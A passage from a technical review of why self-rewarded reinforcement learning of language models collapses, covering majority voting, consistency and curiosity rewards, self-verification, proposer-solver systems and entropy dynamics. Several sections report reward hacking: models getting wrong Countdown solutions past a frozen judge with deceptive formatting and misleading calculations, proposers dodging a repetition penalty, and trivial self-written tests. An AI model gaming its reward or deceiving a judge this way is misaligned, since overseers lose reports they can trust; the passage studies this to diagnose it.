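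An empty output has no final answer, so the distance is undefined. A constant answer earns the maximum reward. If every rollout answers "1", there is no rival answer, so consistency is 1 and volatility is 0. Zhang, Yao and colleagues exclude questions on which all rollouts agree, because such questions usually carry no learning signal. Excluding them avoids rewarding a model that has fully collapsed, but it does not reverse the collapse.

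The stage before that is probably more dangerous. Once a model expects the answer 1 whatever the question, 1 is the nearest answer at every state of a rollout that ends in 1, so that rollout gets a consistency of 1, whereas the five-state derivation above gets 0.4 even if it is correct. A template that states its answer in the first line and then adds padding should also score well, since every later state already contains the answer. With ten states, its consistency would be at least 0.9.

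CoVo's other guard is a curiosity term, which it adds to the reward for each step:

$$r_{\text{cur}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_j(y_j) - \ln\big(\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, U) + 1\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the step, $P$ the model's token distribution and $U$ the uniform one. The first part favours improbable tokens. The second is a penalty that grows as the distribution becomes more peaked, and its purpose is to stop a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating.

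This does discourage templates. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, text the model is certain of scores about −2.6, while text with an entropy of 1 nat per token scores about −1.5. But tokens drawn uniformly at random score about +11.9. After its collapse on DAPO, the majority-vote model wrote random words followed by a constant answer. Such output would score highly on both parts of CoVo's reward, at least if the two parts are added unscaled, as in the published formula.

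Nobody has reported such outputs from CoVo. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that the accuracy of its rewards stayed high during training and was steadier than under majority voting. But their ablation suggests that the curiosity term is harmful by itself, since training on it alone lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 75.8% to 69.5%. Adding the term to the main reward barely changed the score (79.6% with it, 79.5% without).

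### EMPO: agreement in meaning

EMPO rewards answers for sharing a meaning. Zhang, Wu and colleagues compare only the boxed final answers, so sixteen identical answers earn a reward of 1 each, whatever reasoning precedes them.

The guard against trivial solutions excludes questions with very high or very low disagreement, using two thresholds on the per-question answer entropy. If 15 of 16 rollouts agree, the entropy is 0.23, so a lower threshold above this value ends training on the question before all the rollouts agree. But the thresholds don't distinguish a good majority from a bad one. If ten rollouts answer 1 out of habit and six work the problem out, the question may well stay in training, and the habitual answer gets the higher reward.

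When Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 mathematics problems, answer entropy fell and accuracy rose steadily. The failure they saw came from comparing free-form answers. Fixed rules can decide whether two mathematics answers match, but free-form answers need a second model for this. They first used DeBERTa, a language model with 300 million parameters, but it clustered the answers poorly and reward hacking was frequent. Training on free-form questions succeeded after they switched to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that others had fine-tuned to compare answers.

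The paper doesn't describe the hacked outputs. They may have been vague answers that the weak model accepted as equivalent to many others, which would have enlarged their clusters. Still, comparing answers more accurately seems to have been enough to fix the problem. That is easier to explain if the trained model was exploiting errors in the reward than if it was losing diversity in general.

### Programs and self-written tests

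When a model writes both programs and the tests for them, an obvious failure is to write a test that every program passes. For example, a test that a sorting function returns an empty list when given an empty list is correct, but most wrong programs pass it too.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding tests for accepting correct programs would encourage tests like this. Its own reward for a test is

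$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00},$$

where $p_u$ is the probability that the test is correct, and $p_{01}$ and $p_{00}$ are the probabilities that a wrong program passes a correct test and an incorrect one. A correct test that every program passes scores 0. A correct test that only 20% of wrong programs pass scores 0.8.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, describe a related risk they call self-collusion. A single model that can see its own code while writing tests may write trivial tests, because the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak tests. They avoid this by training two models with opposing rewards. Their experiments don't demonstrate self-collusion, because their single-model baseline hides the code from the test writer to prevent it. Both systems use known solutions or tests, so neither is purely self-rewarded.

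### Models that verify their own solutions

In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Giving the same answer to every puzzle doesn't work, because the right expression depends on the numbers. To earn an undeserved reward, the model has to get the judge to accept a wrong expression.

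Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) document this in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, using a frozen copy of the model as the judge. To make manipulation harder, they showed the judge only the text inside the answer tags. They tried four judging prompts, from loosely worded to very explicit.

At first, the judge rejected nearly all wrong solutions under every prompt. As training went on, the model learned to get wrong solutions past the judge under the three less explicit prompts. The judge rejected substantially fewer of them, and the reward drifted away from true accuracy. Under the most explicit prompt, the rejection rate stayed high, and the model improved by about 20%, much as it did with a formal checker. Simonds and colleagues report that models exploited small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations.

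This is some of the clearest evidence for reward exploitation, because the model and task stayed the same and only the wording of the judging prompt changed. A loss of diversity that didn't depend on the reward should have appeared under all four prompts.

He and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for validation. Self-verification led to higher validation accuracy than rewarding the average log-probability of the response. Reward accuracy, the share of the model's verdicts that matched a formal check, dipped around step 200, which they attribute to the policy exploiting the verifier. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising.

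He and colleagues take the recovery in reward accuracy as a sign that the model was learning to solve the puzzles. The rising true reward is better evidence, because reward accuracy can recover even if the judge is as easy to fool as before. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and rejects only 40% of wrong ones. If 20% of the solutions are correct, reward accuracy is 0.50, and if 60% are correct, it is 0.70. Tracking the rejection rate for wrong solutions separately, as Simonds and colleagues did, would show whether the judge had become harder to fool. He and colleagues also give no examples from the dip, so it is unclear what the exploitation looked like.

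They also compared two verification prompts. The first, adapted from Simonds and colleagues, lists four checks: the expression uses only the given numbers, uses each of them once, is a valid expression rather than an equation, and equals the target. The second contains much the same checks but also tells the model to act as a strict verifier, not to look for its own solution, and to reject at once any answer that is missing, empty or made of words. This last instruction explicitly rules out the simplest degenerate outputs.

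Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned only with the second prompt. Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction-tuned version, learned with both, and its reward accuracy stayed stable. Its validation accuracy started above 60%, already higher than the base model's final result, and ended above 80%. He and colleagues conclude that self-verification depends on the ability to follow instructions. This is plausible, but the tuned model was also much better at the puzzle from the start, so fewer wrong solutions reached its judge. The prompts also differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule about empty answers made the difference.

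### Models that write their own questions

In proposer-solver systems, one copy of a model writes questions and another learns to answer them. The proposer may drift towards trivial questions, and several systems guard against this directly. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) gives the proposer no reward if all of the solver's answers match or if none do. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses a KL penalty to keep the proposer from producing meaningless text that the solver can't handle.

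*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect reward exploitation anyway. If the proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds with some probability $p^*$, the proposer can look for tasks that have that success rate no matter what the solver does. For example, if $p^* = 0.5$, it could ask the solver to guess a coin toss. The solver can't improve at such a task, so it learns nothing.

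Something close to this has happened in R-Zero, a widely studied system of this kind. Its proposer gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers agree with the most common one. The solver then trains on questions with agreement between 0.3 and 0.8, using the majority answer as the label. A trivial question gets no reward, but a question with a missing condition or two possible readings can get a high one because it splits the solver's answers.

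Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, check whether they were valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, the share was 27.6%, so filtering lowered the proportion of valid questions.

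To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the other. The two runs looked alike early on, but the repaired set led to a final average of 49.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.5% for the unrepaired set. Invalid questions therefore explain part of the decline, but they may not explain all of it, since R-Zero was 11.6 points below the base model after ten rounds.

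The proposer also got around the repetition penalty. R-Zero groups questions by overlapping word sequences and penalises each question by its group's share of the batch. By the fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from the filtered pool, and R-Zero's method split the largest type into 22 groups. If a type made up 30% of a batch, each of its questions should incur a penalty of 0.30, but splitting them evenly into 22 groups reduces the penalty to about 0.014.

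*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) found that R-Zero's questions also became extremely long, and that they were harder mainly because of their length rather than because they needed deeper reasoning. The number of distinct word pairs rose after 50 steps, largely because the questions were longer, though the rise could be mistaken for growing diversity.

Other measurements also show the labels becoming less accurate. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the estimated accuracy of R-Zero's majority-vote labels fell from 79% to 63%. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) reports a fall from 68.5% to 43.6% over eight rounds in a system for questions about images, even though the proposer and solver had to agree on every label. These declines are harder to interpret because labels also become less accurate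 when valid questions get harder, so some of the decline could be harmless.

By the usual measures, R-Zero's decline does not look like a general loss of diversity. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) followed R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round and then declined, while token-level entropy and two measures of varied wording fluctuated without warning of the decline. Those measures would miss the repetition that Li and colleagues found, because the questions differed in wording and numbers but asked for the same thing. So R-Zero did lose diversity in the types of question it produced, which its repetition penalty doesn't measure.

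## Diversity loss when the reward is correct or random

Models also lose diversity when the reward is correct. Training that rewards only correct answers, as judged against ground truth, can remove most of a model's token entropy, and random rewards can reduce diversity too. Some of the diversity loss in a collapsed self-rewarded model therefore probably comes from the optimisation itself. These control cases help to show whether that part of the loss is enough to destroy accuracy.

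### Entropy under correct rewards

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, the best-known account of this narrowing, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven open models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. Token entropy dropped steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while validation accuracy rose. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in accuracy.

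A simple curve fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and validation score $R$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to each model. Take $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$ as made-up values. Lowering the entropy from 1 to 0.5 then raises the score from 33% to 44%, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0 raises it only to 50%. The score can't go higher than $b - a$, because there is no entropy left to lose. Constants estimated from the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 steps with a typical error of about 1%.

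By the end of these runs, the models had used up nearly all their entropy and their accuracy had levelled off, but it had not collapsed.

### Why the entropy falls

Suppose each token $v$ has its own adjustable score $z(v)$, which determines its probability $p(v)$. Cui and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, an update changes the entropy by

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim p}\big(\log p(v),\, \Delta z(v)\big).$$

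If the update raises the scores of tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. For an ordinary policy-gradient step, *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the change in score as $\Delta z(v) = \eta\, p(v) A(v)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A(v)$ the token's advantage.

For example, suppose a model answers "7" with probability 0.8 and "9" with probability 0.2, and 7 is correct. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. With $\eta = 1$, the scores change by +0.16 and −0.16, and the covariance is 0.071. The probability of 7 rises to 0.85 and the entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.43. If 9 had been correct, the score changes would have the opposite signs and the entropy would rise to 0.57.

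Whether the answer is correct affects this calculation only through the reward. If 7 were wrong but won a majority vote, it would earn the same reward and the entropy would fall by the same amount. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so the reward went mostly to outputs the models were already likely to produce.

The fitted curve describes training with no intervention to preserve entropy, and it isn't a general law about accuracy. Cui and colleagues also tested KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than in the baseline once the baseline's entropy had levelled off. With KL-Cov, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 52.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 45.8% under plain GRPO. Losing diversity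 evidently does harm even when the reward is correct, though in these runs it only lowered the accuracy the model could reach.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models that lose more entropy are also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy less well. This doesn't harm a ground-truth reward, but in self-rewarded training it would make a confidence reward a poorer proxy for correctness, so entropy loss could make the reward easier to exploit. Nobody has directly tested whether it does.

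### How sampling favours common solutions

The example above had only one correct response. A harder problem may have several correct solutions, and training on correct rewards can still remove some of them. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains how. It groups responses into *modes*, each representing one way of reasoning, and distinguishes *moderate sharpening*, in which no correct mode loses probability, from *over-sharpening*, in which at least one does.

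With unlimited samples, the optimum of the usual objective with a KL penalty is moderate sharpening, because every correct mode gets multiplied by the same factor. Real training sees only $G$ rollouts per question. If mode $o_i$ appears $N_i$ times among them and has advantage $A_i$, the policy that training moves towards is

$$\hat\pi(o_i) = \frac{1}{Z'}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{N_i A_i}{\beta G}\right),$$

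with $Z'$ rescaling the total to one. A mode that doesn't appear has $N_i = 0$, so its probability is simply divided by $Z'$. Whenever $Z'$ is above 1, every unsampled mode loses probability, including the correct ones.

Suppose a model has two correct ways to solve a problem, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, and one wrong way with probability 0.4. The rarer correct way is missing from 43% of groups of eight rollouts. If a group without it has five correct rollouts and three wrong ones, then with $\beta = 1$ the common correct way rises to 0.70 and the wrong one falls to 0.21. The rare correct way also falls, to 0.086, although it received no penalty.

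Missing samples are only part of the cause. Even if each way appeared exactly in proportion to its probability, the same formula would lower the rare one slightly, to 0.098, because the score for each way rises in proportion to how often it appears. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly proves that correct responses that start out more probable are more likely to gain probability, and that they gain more when they do. It adds that the distribution over incorrect responses becomes flatter. Majority voting should differ for incorrect responses, since a wrong answer that wins the vote gets a positive advantage and its common routes gain probability as correct ones would. The optimiser may therefore be the cause when a model's reasoning loses variety after majority-vote training.

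*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) simulated GRPO with three equally correct tokens that started with equal probabilities. Chance differences in the first samples were enough to break the tie, and one token dominated within 300 steps. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that in a similar simple setting, both GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, inevitably lose diversity without a KL penalty.

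Fan and colleagues also studied how the narrowing spreads between questions. They trained a tiny classifier on inputs representing Persian cats and rewarded it for answering either "Cat" or "Persian". In every setting it ended up giving only one of these labels, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger groups of samples delayed this but did not prevent it. The classifier also got worse at recognising Siamese cats, which it never saw in training. Its accuracy fell faster when the Siamese input was more similar to the Persian one, because an update for one input also changes the output probabilities for similar inputs.

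The Siamese result shows that optimiser narrowing can be harmful, since accuracy on Siamese inputs fell even though the reward for the related Persian inputs was correct throughout. But the classifier represents each input with four numbers and received no reward for classifying Siamese cats correctly. A language model trained on thousands of varied problems receives correct rewards on many of them, which counteract the narrowing.

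### Random rewards

Random rewards leave the model no proxy to exploit. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each rollout 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for ground-truth training. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from such rewards or got worse. This only partly fits the severe deterioration that Zhao and colleagues saw when they gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-3B, since that model is also a Qwen.

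The successful runs mainly changed the model's style of reasoning. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python code, which it could not run. Of the responses with code, 61% were correct, compared with 28% of the others. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to 95.6%, and the entropy of the choice between code and plain language fell from 0.65 to 0.18 nats. The model lost much of its variety in approach and became more accurate, because the approach it already favoured was the better one.

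Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain how random rewards can favour some outputs over others. With the usual setting, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by 20% since the rollouts were sampled. A token at 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, while a token above 0.83 can never reach it. Clipping therefore cuts off upward pushes on rare tokens more often, and probability shifts towards common ones. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, the runs did not reproduce the rise in code or accuracy within 650 steps. Other runs without clipping went up or down depending on the random seed.

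*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) separates the two limits, and as its title says, only the upper one narrows the model.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO, while GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. In a choice between two equally good options, GRPO increasingly favoured the one that was more likely at the start, and plain REINFORCE did not. The RLOO result is a useful control for the majority-vote collapse on DAPO, since Shafayat and colleagues used RLOO on the same model. Without an informative reward, RLOO doesn't seem to change that model's accuracy much.

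*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest challenge to the clipping explanation. It repeated the random-reward training many times and found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The paper estimates that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping, so clipping could hardly have produced the gains.

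With random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The covariance formula predicts no change in either case, because random advantages are unrelated to probability. Chen, Li and colleagues add the next term of the approximation. With two options and no clipping, random updates lower entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it if the probability is higher. For example, a 60–40 split tends to become more uneven, while a 90–10 split tends to become more even.

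They also conclude that neither rising nor falling entropy reliably causes better or worse performance. A distilled Llama model trained without clipping improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before its gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. In one run on harder problems, entropy fell and the model settled on a poor solution.

Researchers also dispute what the accuracy gains mean. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to data contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate memorised shortcuts. Chen, Li and colleagues reply that a weaker and possibly contaminated Qwen model did not gain much, while the distilled Llama model did. This shows that contamination isn't sufficient for the gains, but it may still be necessary, because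 the Llama model's predecessors also showed signs of it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several such papers, which differ from official or standardised evaluations. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues themselves write that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements in capability.

The entropy result matters more than these disputes for explaining the collapse. A model's outputs can become less diverse even without a reward to exploit, and the effect on accuracy depends on what the model was already likely to produce.

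### Majority voting against ground truth

The cleanest comparison comes from two DAPO runs by He and colleagues that differed only in the source of the reward. Entropy fell faster when the reward came from a majority vote, and only that run lost its accuracy.

The covariance argument suggests why voting narrows the distribution faster. The vote always rewards the most common answer, as when 7 was correct in the example. An answer key sometimes rewards a less common one, and those updates widen the distribution again. He and colleagues did not measure this, so the explanation is an inference from the formula.

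Low entropy alone probably would not have made the ground-truth run collapse, because the models trained by Cui and colleagues approached zero entropy and kept their accuracy. This is evidence against the view that the majority-vote run collapsed only because it had lost more diversity. The code experiments can't test this, because ground-truth training with GRPO barely reduced the model's entropy, which never got near zero.

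*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, reports similar results. It describes some low-entropy runs as productive sharpening. In another run, entropy stayed high but accuracy zigzagged. It recommends reading entropy together with validation accuracy.

He and colleagues also compared different starting models under majority voting. Base models collapsed sooner than fine-tuned ones, even though they start with higher entropy and so have more diversity to lose. If running out of diversity caused the collapse, they should have lasted longer. He and colleagues conclude that low entropy is a consequence of sharpening and not its cause.

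| Starting models | Result of majority-vote training |
|---|---|
| Qwen, specialised in mathematics or fine-tuned on worked solutions | Vote reward stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Qwen, base and instruction-tuned | Vote reward reached 1.0 by step 180 |
| Llama, base | Failed first, at about step 40 |
| Llama, other variants | Failed later, the instruction-tuned model last |

The results are less clear-cut than the conclusion. The instruction-tuned Qwen model saturated along with the base model, and fine-tuning changes a model's accuracy and behaviour as well as its entropy. Size is a further complication, since the smaller models lasted longer than the larger ones. The comparison does rule out a simple rule that the model with the most entropy lasts longest. It fits better with the view that the starting model's favoured answers, and how often they are right, determine the outcome.

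### What narrowing costs

Narrowing may do harm that average accuracy doesn't show, so researchers measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a question is correct. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how ground-truth training often improves pass@1 while making pass@k worse.

A hypothetical example with two questions shows how training can raise single-attempt accuracy but lower the chance of success over many attempts. Before training, a model solves the first question with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.05. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.005. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 27.5% to about 45%. But the average chance of solving a question at least once in 64 attempts falls from 98% to 64%, because the model now rarely solves the second question.

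*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes much of this loss to training on questions the model can already solve. Under standard settings with few rollouts, most updates go to questions on which many attempts would succeed anyway. Further training on these questions sharpens the model without extending what it can solve. In its experiments, the model still learned to solve new problems during training, but the losses masked these gains in pass@k. Giving less weight to questions with high success rates improved pass@k but notably lowered pass@1. The experiments cover one training set and models of about seven billion parameters.

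Fan and colleagues reached a better trade-off by giving more weight to correct responses on questions where they are rare. On Qwen3-14B, pass@8 averaged 78.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 76.4% for GRPO, and average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.2%. The pass@8 gap suggests that over-sharpening under a correct reward lowered that model's score by about two percentage points, far less than the near-total loss of correct solutions after long training on self-certainty.

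## Why collapse depends on the number of training problems

A model earns the same majority-vote reward whether it gives one constant answer to every problem or a separate fixed answer to each. With 500 yes-or-no problems, there are $2^{500}$ ways to assign one answer to each, and only two of them use the same answer throughout. Yet the two collapsed models with printed outputs answered 1 or 0 to everything, so something other than the reward must have caused that outcome. The best clue is that the collapse seems to need many training problems.

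### Few problems are safer than many

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority vote on random subsets of the DAPO problems, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Each problem therefore appeared 600 times in the run with the smallest subset, but only about once in the run with the largest.

The runs on 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, while those on 512 or more collapsed. Across three random seeds, runs on 32 problems never collapsed and runs on 512 always did. On 32 problems, the vote reward quickly reached 1 while the reward according to the answer key stayed high. Since the model earned almost the full vote reward without the usual damage, earning that reward can't be what causes the collapse.

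They suggest that a model trained on a small set overfits locally, learning isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. They report a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. This difference fits their description, but it doesn't explain why a larger set should push the model towards a single answer.

Small training sets might be safe only because most of their majority votes are right. To test this, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During training, the majority vote was right on one or two problems at a few early steps and on none after 100 steps. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved, even though it had learned wrong answers to its training problems.

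They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, for 100 passes each, using the average log-probability as the reward instead of a vote. They tracked the greedy answer, the one the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. For 22 of the 25 problems, training did not change whether this answer was correct, though one wrong answer could have replaced another undetected. So the sharpening theorem's fixed-majority assumption looks reasonable for a single problem, even though it fails in large runs.

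Shafayat and colleagues found something similar when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. By the end, the model gave a single response to nearly every problem, but its accuracy stayed high. Each problem must have had its own response, because one response shared by all 30 would have been wrong on almost all of them. They conjecture that training on such a small set stops by itself once the rollouts for each problem agree. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which the rollouts disagree, until the model finds a simple way to make them agree on every problem.

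Accuracy can still fall on a small set. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, adapted to AIME 2025, became almost fully consistent while its accuracy dropped to zero. Nearly all of its majority votes were wrong from the start, so sharpening alone would have removed its few correct answers. A model that settled on a separate wrong answer to each problem would produce the same consistency and accuracy curves.

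The threshold between 128 and 512 problems isn't universal, since Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in a short run with a different model on 919 older AIME problems.

### How a vote sharpens one problem

Ding explains the effect of dataset size with a simplified mathematical model, in which every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The model answers plus with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

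where $z$ is the problem's logit. At $z = 0$ the model is undecided, and the further $z$ is from zero, the more confident it is. Each update samples three answers, takes the majority and rewards the answers that agree with it. The algorithm is REINFORCE without a baseline, so the reward itself serves as the advantage.

A sampled plus wins the vote if at least one of the other two answers is also plus, which has probability $1-(1-p)^2$. A sampled minus wins with probability $1-p^2$. A rewarded plus raises the logit in proportion to $1-p$, and a rewarded minus lowers it in proportion to $p$. The average change, called the drift, is therefore

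$$F = p(1-p)\big[1-(1-p)^2\big] - (1-p)\,p\,\big[1-p^2\big] = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The drift is positive when plus is the favourite and negative when minus is, so the favourite gains on average, which is ordinary sharpening. As confidence grows, the drift rises from 0.048 at $p = 0.6$ to a peak of 0.096 at $p = 0.79$, then falls to 0.043 at $p = 0.95$, where $p$ has little room left to rise.

The drift peaks at a logit of $\ln(2+\sqrt{3})$, or about 1.317. Raising the logit raises the drift between −1.317 and 1.317, which corresponds to probabilities from 0.21 to 0.79, and lowers it outside this uncertain range.

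### A parameter that every problem shares

In a real network, training on one problem also changes the answers to others. Ding represents this by splitting each logit into two parts,

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone, all the problems share $v$, and the coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects each logit. In a language model, $v$ could stand for anything that moves all the answers the same way, such as a preference for a particular number.

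With $N$ problems, a step size of $\eta$ and the sampling noise averaged out, the logits follow

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average drift over all problems. The first term is the problem's own sharpening. It shrinks as the training set grows, because each problem gets only $1/N$ of the training. The second term comes from the shared parameter, which receives a signal from every problem, so it doesn't shrink with $N$. The coupling is squared because it scales both the problems' effect on $v$ and the effect of $v$ on the problems.

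Suppose half of the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus, all with the same confidence. Their drifts then cancel and the shared parameter stays put. If sampling noise happens to raise every logit by 0.1, the drifts no longer cancel, and the result depends on how confident the model was:

| Confidence before the shift | Upward drift of problems leaning to plus | Downward drift of problems leaning to minus | The shared shift |
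|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.047 | Grows |
| 2.0 | 0.076 | 0.084 | Shrinks |

Undecided problems therefore amplify any push they have in common, and confident problems resist it.

The same arithmetic shows why a ground-truth reward normally prevents this. The drift towards the correct answer then has size $p(1-p)$, which weakens as the model becomes surer of that answer. If the model already favours the correct answer on most problems, a shift towards plus weakens the upward drifts and strengthens the downward ones, so the shift shrinks however confident the model is. In this model, sharing parameters is harmful only when the reward follows the model's own preferences.

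### The race

The shared shift can't grow forever, because the problems also become more confident and leave the uncertain range. If the confidence is $a$ and the shared shift is $w$, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(a), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\lambda^2 F'(a)\,w.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

$$\frac{d\ln w}{da} = \lambda^2 N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}.$$

Adding this up from the initial confidence to the edge of the uncertain range gives the total growth of the shift:

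$$\left(\frac{F^*}{F(a)}\right)^{\lambda^2 N},$$

where $F^* = 0.096$ is the peak drift. More problems mean slower sharpening, which leaves the shared shift more time to grow.

An initial confidence of 0.5 means the model gives its favourite answer 62% of the time. With that confidence and a coupling of 0.1, the initial drift is 0.058, so the ratio in the brackets is 1.67. With 100 problems, the exponent is 1, and the shift grows by a factor of 1.67 before the problems settle. With 1,000 problems, the exponent is 10, and the shift grows by a factor of about 170.

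Collapse requires the shift to become large enough to flip the problems that lean the other way. If noise starts it off at size $\delta$, the critical number of problems is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}.$$

The starting size is hard to calculate exactly, so Ding estimated the numerator from simulations with real sampling and voting, and got 2.64. The formula then gives

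$$N_c \approx \frac{2.64}{0.01 \times 0.514} \approx 510$$

for this example, and the simulated runs had a 50% chance of collapse at 536 problems. This match is less impressive than it looks, because the 2.64 comes partly from the same simulations. Better evidence is that one constant roughly fits a wide range of couplings and initial confidences, for which the critical number varied from 60 to 8,740.

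In these simulations, the model's most likely answer was initially correct on 80% of the problems. Below the critical number of problems, accuracy stayed near 80%. Well above it, the vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%, because the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem. Close to the critical number, runs with identical settings sometimes collapsed and sometimes didn't, depending on sampling noise in about the first 100 passes.

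Other settings mattered less than the coupling and the initial confidence. Increasing the batch from 8 to 128 problems only raised the critical number from 355 to 765. GRPO with three rollouts gave 548, almost the same as REINFORCE, and 16 rollouts raised this to 1,557. With the Adam optimiser, the critical number was about nine times higher but depended on the coupling in the same way.

Models that started outside the uncertain range, at initial confidences of 1.4 to 2.0, did not change their answer to any problem, even with 16,384 problems. This would help explain why base models, which start out less certain, collapse sooner than fine-tuned ones. It may also explain why Shafayat and colleagues' run on the easiest third of the DAPO problems stayed stable with about 5,800 problems, since a model tends to give the same answer each time to an easy problem.

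The critical number of 510 in the example is close to the threshold that He and colleagues found, but only by coincidence. Ding chose the coupling of 0.1 for the simulations and did not measure it in a language model. A coupling of 0.2 would lower the critical number to about 130.

### When sharing helps

Shared parameters can also protect a model. Training on one problem may make the model more confident in whatever answer it already prefers on other problems, which speeds up their sharpening and gets them out of the uncertain range sooner. Ding adds this effect with a strength $\mu$, and for the example above the critical number becomes

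$$N_c = \frac{1}{0.00195 - \mu^2}.$$

At $\mu = 0.03$ it rises from about 510 to about 950. The denominator reaches zero at $\mu = 0.044$, and at or above that value no number of problems should cause a collapse. In the simulations, runs with $\mu$ of 0.05 or more never collapsed, even with 32,768 problems.

Training a language model on one problem can improve its answers to others. He and colleagues trained their model separately on six problems for which the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong, and the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. Ding's equations describe a slightly different effect, which strengthens existing answers, but this result shows that problems share more than a pull towards a common answer.

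### Removing the shared direction from a network

Ding also tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. Given six digits, the network had to decide whether the first three add up to more than the last three. It first learned from labelled examples until it was right 82% to 92% of the time, then trained on its own majority votes.

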